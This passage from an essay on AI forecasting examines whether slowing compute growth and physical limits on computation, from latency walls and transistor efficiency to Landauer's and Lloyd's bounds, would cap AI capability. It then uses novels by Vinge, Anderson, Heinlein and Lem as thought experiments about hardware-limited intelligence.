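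The top row has almost 100 times as much compute as the twofold row. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponents, and with no change in method, growing compute fivefold a year for five years would remove 76% of the reducible error, while growing it twofold a year would remove 46%.

Growth in training compute may already have slowed, at least for publicly known individual runs. At fivefold growth a year, someone should have completed a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Hardware is probably not the reason. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site is equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. At the speed per H100 that Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1, the site could do 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, four times Grok 4's total.

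### How much a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiments, which also use compute. A compute slowdown therefore slows the growth of both. If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon.

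Two estimates from the paper show how this works. A 1% increase in training compute raises the horizon by about 0.45%, and a 1% increase in experimental compute eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 0.95%. Together they give

growth in ln(horizon) = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth in ln(compute)

With compute growing fivefold a year, the horizon doubles about every six months. With twofold growth, it doubles every 13 or 14 months.

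The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then projects a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it projects the same horizon seven years later than the simple trend does. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

In a test of one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the horizon rose roughly as a power law over about four orders of magnitude in compute, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays are much longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

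The model's main weakness is its assumption that AI systems doing research couldn't replace any experiments. Including human staff changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. Including AI labor could change much more. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, without faster growth in training compute. That doesn't fit a rule in which progress and compute always move together.

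The spending forecasts are also out of date. They come from a September 2025 news report with a headline figure of $350 billion. According to ETV Bharat, The Wall Street Journal now puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing through 2030 at about $750 billion. The two totals may not cover the same costs, but the slowdown in the paper's scenario could well come later than 2028.

### Slower after 2030, or sooner

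Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that the inputs to AI could not keep growing at their current rate much past 2030. TSMC could make perhaps five times as many AI chips by making them in place of phone chips, but making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would require about 40%. He concluded that AI would either reach transformative abilities by about 2030 or start to improve much more slowly.

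If US AI data centers needed 100 GW in 2030 and their demand kept doubling every year, by 2033 they would need more power than the whole country generated on average in 2023 (477 GW).

Others expect the change sooner. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and his argument that reinforcement learning has used up the early increases that required little compute supports this. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Using the table's figures, that is 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, not far above what cheaper chips would deliver on a fixed budget. Repeating the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. The essay also expects natural text to run out around the time this slowdown begins.

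Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and concludes that present trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for an earlier slowdown include a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. It also allows for an acceleration if AI automates much of AI research.

The most important reply to the pessimists is that AI now earns revenue, which can pay for further expansion. Forecasts that assume a fixed amount of investment leave this out, and so predict that the build-out will end when investors lose patience. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while its spending on computing has grown fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In an August 2026 analysis of the company's finances, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely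 to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute.

Tenfold annual growth cannot last long either, since it would take a company from $10 billion of revenue to $1 trillion in two years. More revenue also doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a memory factory. Revenue could still fund the build-out for the next few years, and if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, the spending and power use that look impossible today would be smaller shares of a larger GDP and electricity supply. Whether AI speeds up growth that much depends on the systems developers can train before the slowdown.

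## The ceiling that physics sets on computing

Even with unlimited money, memory and power, developers would eventually reach physical limits. The time it takes to move data between chips during a training run sets the nearest one. The energy a transistor needs to switch sets a more distant limit, and thermodynamics and quantum mechanics set the most distant ones.

### Delay inside a single training run

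In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) asked how large a three-month training run could get with unlimited chips. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model with twice as many parameters takes four times as much arithmetic to train. If the batch size stays the same, the arithmetic in each batch only doubles. To finish in three months, the developer needs four times as many chips, so each chip does half as much arithmetic per batch.

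During small calculations, a chip spends some of its time idle, waiting for data from memory. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers stays fully busy only if the matrices it multiplies have at least about 900 numbers on each side. Exchanging results with other chips causes similar delays.

In simulations, H100 utilization falls below 80% of what one chip can sustain alone when a run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for a mixture-of-experts model. Larger runs are still possible, but each added chip contributes less.

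At some point, extra chips stop helping at all. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this "latency wall" from the steps that have to happen in order. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with B tokens in a batch it needs 20N/B updates. For each update, the data passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, which covers starting the calculation and sharing the result, however many chips take part. Therefore

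N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × layers × delay)

Each update to a 120-layer model takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allows at most about 1.8 billion updates. At four million tokens per batch, the largest model that can be trained in that time has roughly 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, utilization would start to fall in late 2027, and developers would reach the latency wall in early 2032. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the dates would be 2029 and 2037. Developers could run out of money first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

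Neither limit is exact, because both vary with the square of the training time and of the batch size. Doubling the batch would allow a run four times as large, but larger batches help only up to a "critical" size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that this size grows with the amount of training text and hardly depends on the size of the model. When Epoch AI used the measured growth rate in its model of training runs, utilization began to fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. With a faster rate that DeepSeek had reported, it began to fall at 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

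Better hardware would help less. If every delay were cut to a tenth, utilization would still fall at 10²⁹ FLOP. Raising that threshold to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP would require both the shorter delays and links between all the chips as fast as the links inside one server. Since 2017, delay has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware feature.

These limits apply to a single run in which all the chips stay synchronized. Methods such as DiLoCo, which let copies of a model train separately for hundreds of steps, might avoid them, but nobody has tried this at close to the necessary scale. Research experiments and inference consist of many separate jobs, so the latency wall does not limit their total compute.

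### How efficient transistors can get

Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Each transistor is a switch that holds a small electric charge, and a conventional chip turns most of that charge's energy into heat whenever the transistor switches. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the smallest possible energy for one operation by adding the two costs:

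- transistors: energy per switch × number of switches
- wires: capacitance per meter × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire holds per volt. Chipmakers hardly reduced capacitance per meter of wire between 2007 and 2022, so most of the possible energy savings come from shorter wires and lower voltages.

To estimate the number of switches, the researchers started with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during each operation. A real chip also needs control circuits, so they allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches.

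The central estimate is that CMOS could reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so this equals about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's figure.

The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s, counting from the H100's release in 2022. Dettmers thinks GPUs have almost stopped improving, and he could be right about the engineering, but this estimate suggests that physics still allows large gains.

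Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about ten times as much as the electricity to run it for five years. If such chips became free but no more efficient, computing would be only 11 times cheaper.

### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

A more basic limit applies to any machine that erases information, whatever it is made of. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published it in 1961, and *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, outlines the argument.

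The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one. Erasing a bit seems to do exactly that, because it turns both 0 and 1 into 0. The difference between the two must therefore survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. This doubles the number of states those molecules could be in. Their entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so doubling W adds k ln 2. At temperature T, that much extra entropy means releasing heat of at least

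kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A colder chip would release less heat, but on Earth, cooling it would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

*The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites an experimental test from 2012. Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored one bit in the position of a tiny glass bead, which a laser held in one of two places. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat released came to kT ln 2.

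Researchers still disagree about the theory. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the unavoidable increase in entropy to measurement. The philosopher John Norton argues that random thermal motion forces molecular-scale devices to waste more energy than Landauer's argument implies.

A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but ordinary logic routinely discards information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs, leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

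Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs its steps backwards, which leaves its working memory blank without erasing anything.

Reversible computing takes roughly twice as many steps and more memory. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell adds that reversible circuits are larger, slower and more sensitive to noise, and that engineers have not worked out how to keep them synchronized. Correcting errors also produces information that the computer must eventually erase. Reversible computing might allow far more computation per joule, but nobody has shown that it would be practical for AI.

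### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd also calculated a limit that applies even to reversible machines. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ simple logical operations a second, though Lloyd does not claim that anyone could build one. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy. Real laptops are far slower because almost all their energy is locked up in matter and they use billions of electrons to store each bit.

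### Joules per operation

The table converts these limits, a real chip and the brain into joules per event:

| | What one event is | Joules per event |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | one 16-bit FLOP | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Human brain | one spike through one synapse | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Transistor limit | one 16-bit FLOP | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Transistor limit | one 4-bit FLOP | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Landauer's limit, 300 kelvin | one bit erased | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |

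The H100's figure is based on 10¹⁵ operations a second at 700 watts and leaves out cooling. At 40% utilization, each useful operation would take two and a half times as much energy. Newer chips are more efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the best chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, though probably at lower precision.

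The figure for the brain's energy per event assumes that the brain uses 20 watts and that 10¹⁴ spikes pass through its synapses each second. Estimates of the spike rate range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, so the energy per event could be ten times higher or lower. The power figure is less uncertain, since a whole person at rest uses only 60 to 80 watts, according to *But won’t we run out of data*.

A FLOP may involve thousands of transistor switches, and a synaptic event might be worth anywhere from less than one FLOP to 100. Erasing a bit is a much smaller step than either. The H100 uses 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit per FLOP, but this does not mean that chips could become 240 million times as efficient. Forethought estimates that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, because two 8-bit numbers go in, only one comes out, and the intermediate steps lose a little more. On that basis,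 the energy efficiency of chips that still erase information could improve about three-million-fold from its early 2025 level.

The H100 uses only three or four times as much energy per operation as the brain uses per synaptic event, but if reproducing a synaptic event took 100 FLOP, the brain would be 350 times as efficient as the chip. A chip at the transistor limit could do about 60 16-bit operations with the energy of one synaptic event, so it would be roughly as efficient as the brain even on fairly demanding assumptions about synapses.

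Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell rounds this to a million and replies that no practical machine could be that much more efficient than the brain. Cannell, who takes the brain's power as 10 watts, puts the energy of a synaptic event at 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionth of that, 10⁻¹⁹ joules, is enough to erase 35 bits at Landauer's limit but to operate only about three of the lowest-energy transistors in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Cannell concludes that a machine doing the same work with so little energy would have to be reversible. This is a good argument against expecting a millionfold gain from conventional chips, but it does not rule out gains from better algorithms that do not copy the brain's operations.

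### From a limit on compute to a limit on capability

Scaling laws suggest that each equal gain in capability takes a constant multiple of compute. If each gain takes m times as much compute, and physics allows R times as much as people use now, then

number of gains left = log R / log m

Forethought gives rough values for R. Chips could become about 100 times as efficient within present technology, or a million times if they came close to Landauer's limit. AI's share of the world's electricity could grow about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by about 3,000. Together, the larger share and the larger supply would allow about five tenfold increases. Capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more.

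| Ceiling | Tenfold increases left | Hundredfold increases left | Equivalent in recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor limit, same power as now | 2 | 1 | 1.4 years |
| Latency wall for one training run | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3 years |
| Transistor limit, solar power on Earth | 7 | 3.5 | 5 years |
| Landauer's limit, solar power on Earth | 11 | 5.5 | 8 years |
| Landauer's limit, all the Sun's output | 20 | 10 | 14 years |

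The hundredfold column is based on Cannell's observation that each new generation of GPT models seemed to take about 100 times as much compute as the one before. The last column uses the formula from the study behind the ECI, in which a tenfold increase in training compute raises capability about as much as eight months of recent progress at the frontier. The table assumes that training methods stay the same and that the largest run keeps its share of all AI compute.

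The formula is unreliable over 20 tenfold increases, because researchers fitted it to a much smaller range. Forethought's energy figures are also slightly out of date, since AI data centers have already used some of the room for growth it allowed for. But the calculation shows why even huge physical limits permit only a modest number of equal steps. Capturing all the Sun's output would provide a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth, but by this formula would add only about six years' worth of progress.

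Better algorithms could raise capability without more compute. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 12 more factors of ten. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ to train, which suggests room for at least five factors of ten. It adds four to ten more because people learn from poor data and evolution was limited by biology. The estimate is very loose because it assumes that a FLOP in GPT-6 would be as useful as one in the brain.

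Cannell is much less optimistic about sudden gains from software. Evolution produced similar neural circuits in several distant lineages, and AI researchers then found similar methods, so he doubts that anyone will find a far better design. He compares this with video games, whose programmers usually learned within a few years what each new console could do. The convergence between evolution and AI research is some evidence that neural networks are a good general approach, but little evidence of how efficiently developers can train them. Training efficiency has improved severalfold a year.

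Even under a fixed ceiling, AI could also run as more copies and think for longer. At the transistor limit, a one-gigawatt data center could do 2.9 × 10²³ 16-bit operations a second. That is enough to run about three billion minds at human speed using Byrnes's upper value for the brain, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about three million using Carlsmith's high value. Both figures assume that someone has found the algorithm for such a mind and that moving data takes no energy. These minds could also work on a problem for years, although some problems are hard to divide up.

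### Problems that stay hard

The writer Ramez Naam argued that superhuman AI would bring little sudden change because interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, for example, a system twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

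Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a famously hard problem, yet programs have solved one case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a route through 1.9 million places that is less than 0.05% longer than the best possible. Naam's calculation also holds computing resources fixed. His argument gives a reason to expect diminishing returns, but it does not show that AI would stop near human level, because people face the same hard problems.

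Some problems would be too hard for any physical computer to solve. One example is finding the setting that opens a lock with 500 switches, when only one setting works and the lock gives no clues about which. Even the best possible quantum search would take about 2²⁵⁰ steps. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need around 10¹⁷ years at full speed, millions of times the age of the universe. More intelligence would help only if the lock had a pattern to discover.

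### What the brain proves

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts, so physics permits at least human-level intelligence in an object of that mass and power. This does not prove that a transistor-based machine can match the brain on the same power, or that people can find the right algorithm.

The human brain does not set an upper limit for machines, because it developed under constraints they do not share. It had to fit through the birth canal, its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and people cannot directly copy what someone else has learned. Cannell thinks brains are close to the best that evolution could build from living cells, but a one-gigawatt data center has 50 million times as much power as a brain. Even among people, power use is a poor guide to ability, since John von Neumann's brain presumably used about as much energy as anyone else's.

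## Fictional worlds in which hardware limits intelligence

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, he forecast that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called this the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement over several decades.

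Two of his best-known novels describe the opposite case, in which something stops progress before machines become intelligent. They can't show whether advanced AI depends on hardware, but they help readers work out what else would have to be true if it did.

### Hardware first, then the software

Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware was as powerful as the brain. He said weaker hardware might be enough for a mind that was "literally slow", but called this exception far-fetched. By Byrnes's upper estimate for the brain, a home computer of 1995 was about a million times too slow. Even with enough memory, it would need 12 days for one second of thought.

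That exception applies to running a finished mind. Vinge expected finding the software to take many experiments and false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In Cotra's later estimate, finding a mind also takes more computing power than running one.

Participants at a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes disagreed about how powerful the brain was. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority agreed with Moravec that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers could be ten billion times too weak. The fastest machines then ran at roughly 10¹¹ FLOP/s, so the two minority views put the brain at about 10¹⁴ and 10²¹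 FLOP/s. The first figure matches Byrnes's upper value, and the second is the level Carlsmith thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed.

Vinge wrote that if the higher figure was right, the Singularity might never happen. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. Instead, engineers kept improving chips without human-level machines to design them. The New Carlisle data center now has a top speed of about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, close to the pessimists' figure.

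Vinge also doubted that speed alone was enough. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks better. He asked whether a dog's mind, run on a very fast computer for the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life, would gain any human insight. He thought a cleverly rewired dog's mind might be different. Training a larger language model is more like the rewiring, because the extra compute changes the model itself rather than just running it faster.

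### A galaxy with four kinds of physics

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) takes place in a Milky Way where physical law varies with distance from the center. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes its four "Zones of Thought" as regions with different physical limits:

| Zone | Where it is | What minds and machines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The galaxy's core | Almost no intelligence of any kind |
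| Slow Zone | Around the Depths, including Earth | Human-level thought, but no true AI and no travel faster than light |
| Beyond | Farther out | Conscious AI and faster-than-light travel, both better with distance from the core |
| Transcend | The outermost region | Superhuman minds that people can't understand |

A machine that moves between zones keeps its parts and programs, but its abilities change. As a ship travels inward through the Beyond, its automation works less and less well. In a 1999 interview with the science fiction journal Prometheus, Vinge said that a superhuman being in the Slow Zone would die, suspend its operations or become dumber. Human minds lose less of their ability on the way in, but a crew that reached the Unthinking Depths could no longer operate their ship, so they would never get out.

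At the end of the novel, the Slow Zone expands by thousands of light-years. This destroys a hostile superintelligence called the Blight but also wrecks thousands of civilizations whose machines need the physics of the Beyond. A few humans are left on a planet with medieval technology. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* discusses their ship's computer, Oobii, which in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), can't run at its normal level of automation.

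Oobii is the cleanest experiment in the series, because its hardware, software and stored knowledge stay the same and only the physics changes. The ship's library can't make it intelligent again, but much of the knowledge is still useful. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge explains that the library contains thousands of years of work by hobbyists on how to get from medieval technology to spaceflight. The heroine, Ravna, uses it to help the local people skip whole stages of development. But she also runs the planet's new phone network through the ship, so a single failure could disable the whole network.

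### Why Vinge limited his own future

Vinge told McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". He explained why he invented them in a 2003 interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke. He liked stories about interstellar empires, but thought that by the time such empires existed, superhuman minds would probably run them. Neither he nor his readers could follow the thoughts of such minds. One solution was a disaster that set technology back, and the other was the zones, which he called "a very tunable restriction on progress".

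*Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* similarly reports that Vinge considered superintelligence so all-encompassing that writing about it directly would be boring or impossible. *A Finite Future* (2011) calls the whole idea of the Singularity "completely kooky", but says Vinge's belief in it forced him to work hard to find ways to avoid it in fiction.

The zones also separate humans from superhuman minds by distance rather than time. Vinge forecast that such minds were a few decades away in the real world, but in the novel they already exist in another part of the galaxy. He saw a parallel with Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe.

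Vernor Vinge told Gizmodo that the zones in his novels rest on an essentially "magical" assumption and that in reality we are probably all in the Slow Zone. Taken literally, the second remark would contradict his forecast of superhuman AI, since nobody can build a superhuman mind in the Slow Zone. He more likely meant that no part of the real galaxy has physics more favorable to advanced minds than ours.

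### Zones as limits on computation

Some readers think the zones follow a definite rule. Pearlmutter suggests that Vinge, as a joke, built a cosmology from theoretical computer science instead of physics. In this account, space contains particles that interfere with computation. They form a gas in the Beyond that thins towards the outer edge, and they are absent from the Transcend.

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose one program needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and another needs 2ⁿ. At size 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about 10³⁰. A computer doing 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish the first almost instantly but need 40 million years for the second. Doubling the number of chips would only let the second program solve a problem of size 101 in the same time.

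*Re* (1999), a post on a futurist mailing list, reports that Vinge suggested elsewhere that the zones are limits on computation. The post speculates that computers in the Beyond might efficiently solve NP-complete problems, whose proposed answers can be checked quickly but which no known method solves quickly in every case. Civilizations there could then use such computers to design AI and plan faster-than-light journeys.

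On this reading, intelligence depends on the kind of computer that local physics allows, since no practical number of ordinary chips in the Slow Zone could match a computer in the Beyond. Pearlmutter adds that if people can build quantum computers, Earth may not be in the Slow Zone by these definitions. Quantum computers now exist, but nobody knows how to make them solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

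The interpretation explains why superhuman minds fail in the Slow Zone, but not why human-level AI also fails there. Human brains work in the Slow Zone, so a limit that prevents human-level AI must make chips much less efficient than neurons, unless brains do something no program can compute, as Penrose believes.

Vinge avoids part of this difficulty in his remarks to Prometheus, where he says only that superhuman minds are impossible in the Slow Zone. But if human-level machines were possible there, someone could run one very fast, which Vinge classed as weak superhumanity in his 1993 essay. The Slow Zone therefore has to limit how fast minds run as well as how well they think.

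### Thousands of years of old software

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place in the Slow Zone about 8,000 years from now. Human traders called the Qeng Ho travel between stars at a large fraction of the speed of light. Their computers are powerful but have never become intelligent. The traders keep programs from every earlier age, so a programmer who needs something new usually searches the archive for old pieces that will fit together. Their clock starts at the zero point of the Unix operating system, though they believe it starts at the first Moon landing, several months earlier.

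Vinge (2005) used the novel as an example in a talk to programmers that April. He advised them to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each, rather than rely on one trend or grand forecast. Three of his scenarios followed possible paths for hardware. In the first, a catastrophe destroys computing because nearly everything depends on semiconductors. In the second, "Legacy Software Forever", hardware improves exponentially and then levels off. The novel takes place thousands of years after that point. In the third, hardware keeps improving until the Singularity.

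The plateau in the talk could start with software rather than hardware. Programmers may be unable to manage complexity beyond a certain point. Research in physics and materials then stalls because it needs better software, and without that research, chips stop improving. People living through this could easily think that hardware was the original cause.

In another talk that September, Vinge (2005) repeated a mock law for this scenario, which he called Murphy's Law trumping Moore's Law:

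maximum effectiveness of software = constant × log(effectiveness of hardware)

If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 10, speeding up a computer from a million to a trillion operations a second only raises the maximum from 6 to 12. The study behind the ECI also ties capability to the logarithm of compute, but with a separate term for better methods. Vinge's law limits even the best possible software, so no discovery could get around it.

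The novel's premise depends on that extra assumption. Suppose hardware stopped improving but programmers still made their methods 1% more efficient each year. After 5,000 years, the methods would be about 4 × 10²¹ times as efficient. If efficiency and compute multiplied, as the usual formula assumes, even an old home computer could then do the work of a huge data center. A fixed stock of hardware can prevent AI for thousands of years only if algorithms also nearly stop improving, or if better algorithms are useless without more compute. Otherwise, the Qeng Ho's ships would hold a vast compute overhang, with far more computing power than AI would need after one good discovery.

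The lack of AI affects the whole society. The Qeng Ho's enemies, the Emergents, use a modified brain infection to make people obsessed with a single task, then use these "Focused" people as system components to do work that automation can't. Civilizations also collapse repeatedly. Vinge told Prometheus that one planetary system in the book had removed so much slack for efficiency that a small breakdown could spread, while special interests made its rules ever more rigid. The mailing-list post attributes the collapses more to accumulated software bugs.

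In the novel, unlike the talk, the failure of AI has a hidden physical cause. The characters don't know that they live in the Slow Zone, and neither does a reader who hasn't read *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The characters call AI and similar hopes the "failed dreams". Their evidence is consistent with a law of physics, a limit on the complexity people can manage, or one good idea that everybody has missed. They also guess the galaxy's structure backwards, and the novel's hero, Pham Nuwen, sets off towards the core to look for advanced civilizations.

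A real plateau in AI would be hard to interpret for the same reason. If progress stopped for twenty years, Dettmers could blame the physics of chips, and Yudkowsky could say researchers had not found the right algorithm. Researchers would have to test each explanation separately, for example by measuring how close chips were to the known limits of transistors.

### Faster neurons, more parts and separate levels

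Clute (2020), in the *Introduction* to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, traces the novel's zones to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954). In Anderson's novel, the solar system leaves a region of space that had slowed electromagnetic and electrochemical processes since ancient times. People and animals become far more intelligent because their brains speed up. Later, a starship flies back into the region, and its crew can't understand the controls until the ship comes out again.

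Anderson changes the speed of neurons but not the layout of the brain. The novel therefore assumes the compute view for brains, in which faster hardware produces deeper thought from the same design. Vinge's fast dog is an objection to this assumption. Anderson might answer that neurons don't simply run a fixed program, and that faster signals could let a brain hold more ideas together at once, but the novel takes this for granted.

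In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the government of a lunar colony keeps adding memory banks and other units to its main computer. At about 15 billion artificial neurons, one and a half times Heinlein's figure for the human brain, the computer becomes conscious and starts making jokes, though nobody programmed it to do so. After bombs hit the Moon near the end of the book, the computer still does its routine work but no longer talks, and the narrator never learns why.

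This is the simplest version of the compute view, because intelligence depends only on the number of parts. Real hardware doesn't work this way. An H100 contains 80 billion transistors but can't do anything until someone loads a program. The comparison with neurons is inexact, since a transistor does far less than a neuron, but adding chips to an idle cluster also gives it no new skills until developers use them to train a model.

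Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) suggests that adding more of the same hardware is not enough to reach higher intelligence. Its narrator is an American military supercomputer that has lost interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. Golem says that intelligence comes in levels with gaps between them, and that a mind can't cross a gap by growing steadily but has to rebuild itself without knowing beforehand whether the new design will work. Another machine, Honest Annie, is more advanced and doesn't talk to people at all.

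Lem's levels depend on how a mind is organized, so the story also overlaps with the view that the right algorithm matters most. But Golem does not suggest that a better design would run on a small computer. If Lem's levels existed, scaling laws measured below a gap between levels would not predict what happened beyond it.

| Story | What changes | What stays the same | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
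| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Physics | A machine's parts, programs and knowledge | Intelligence needs a particular kind of hardware |
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | Time | Hardware | Physical limits stop progress |
| *Brain Wave* | Speed of neurons | The layout of the brain | Capability comes from computing power |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Number of parts | The kind of part | Capability comes from computing power |
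| *Golem XIV* | The design of a mind | The laws of physics | More of the same hardware is not enough |

None of these stories assumes that advanced AI could run on a small computer. The plot set in the Slow Zone would not work if a home computer there could become superhuman.

### What a story can test

Novelists can imagine experiments that researchers can't run, such as holding an industry's hardware fixed for 5,000 years or moving a data center to a place with different physics. This lets them separate causes that occur together in the historical record, such as growing compute and better methods. *A Deepness in the Sky* removes the growth in compute and leaves everything else, which makes it obvious that a limit on hardware has to come with some limit on algorithms.

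A detailed story also lets readers check whether its assumptions fit together. In messages that *Re* quotes, the economist Robin Hanson did this with *A Deepness in the Sky*. He found it plausible that limits on software complexity could prevent AI, and perhaps long life too. But he could not see why physics had made so little progress, why nobody had anything like advanced nanotechnology, or why each solar system held only billions of people and left most of its material unused. The reply suggested, for example, that taking giant planets apart would be slow, and that people who expected their civilization to fall within a few thousand years might not bother.

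Hanson was frustrated that readers could not tell whether Vinge had good reasons for a detail, had chosen it to make the story easier, or had not noticed it. He suspected that Vinge did not believe in the limits, and the interviews largely confirm this. Vinge wanted human characters in the far future, so he needed something to stop superhuman minds from taking over, whatever he thought would happen in reality.

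Other writers face the same pressure. Vinge told Blaschke that in much hard science fiction he could see where the author had added something to keep superhuman intelligence away or offstage. Many stories therefore limit AI because readers want to follow human heroes, and such stories, however numerous, are not evidence that the limits exist.

A novel can't produce a result that its author did not allow. Heinlein's computer woke up because Heinlein decided it would, whereas AlexNet could have failed when Krizhevsky trained it. Some thought experiments in science do better by starting from premises that people already accept and deriving a contradiction. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. Vinge's zones don't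 work this way, because their premise that physics limits intelligence is the claim in question.

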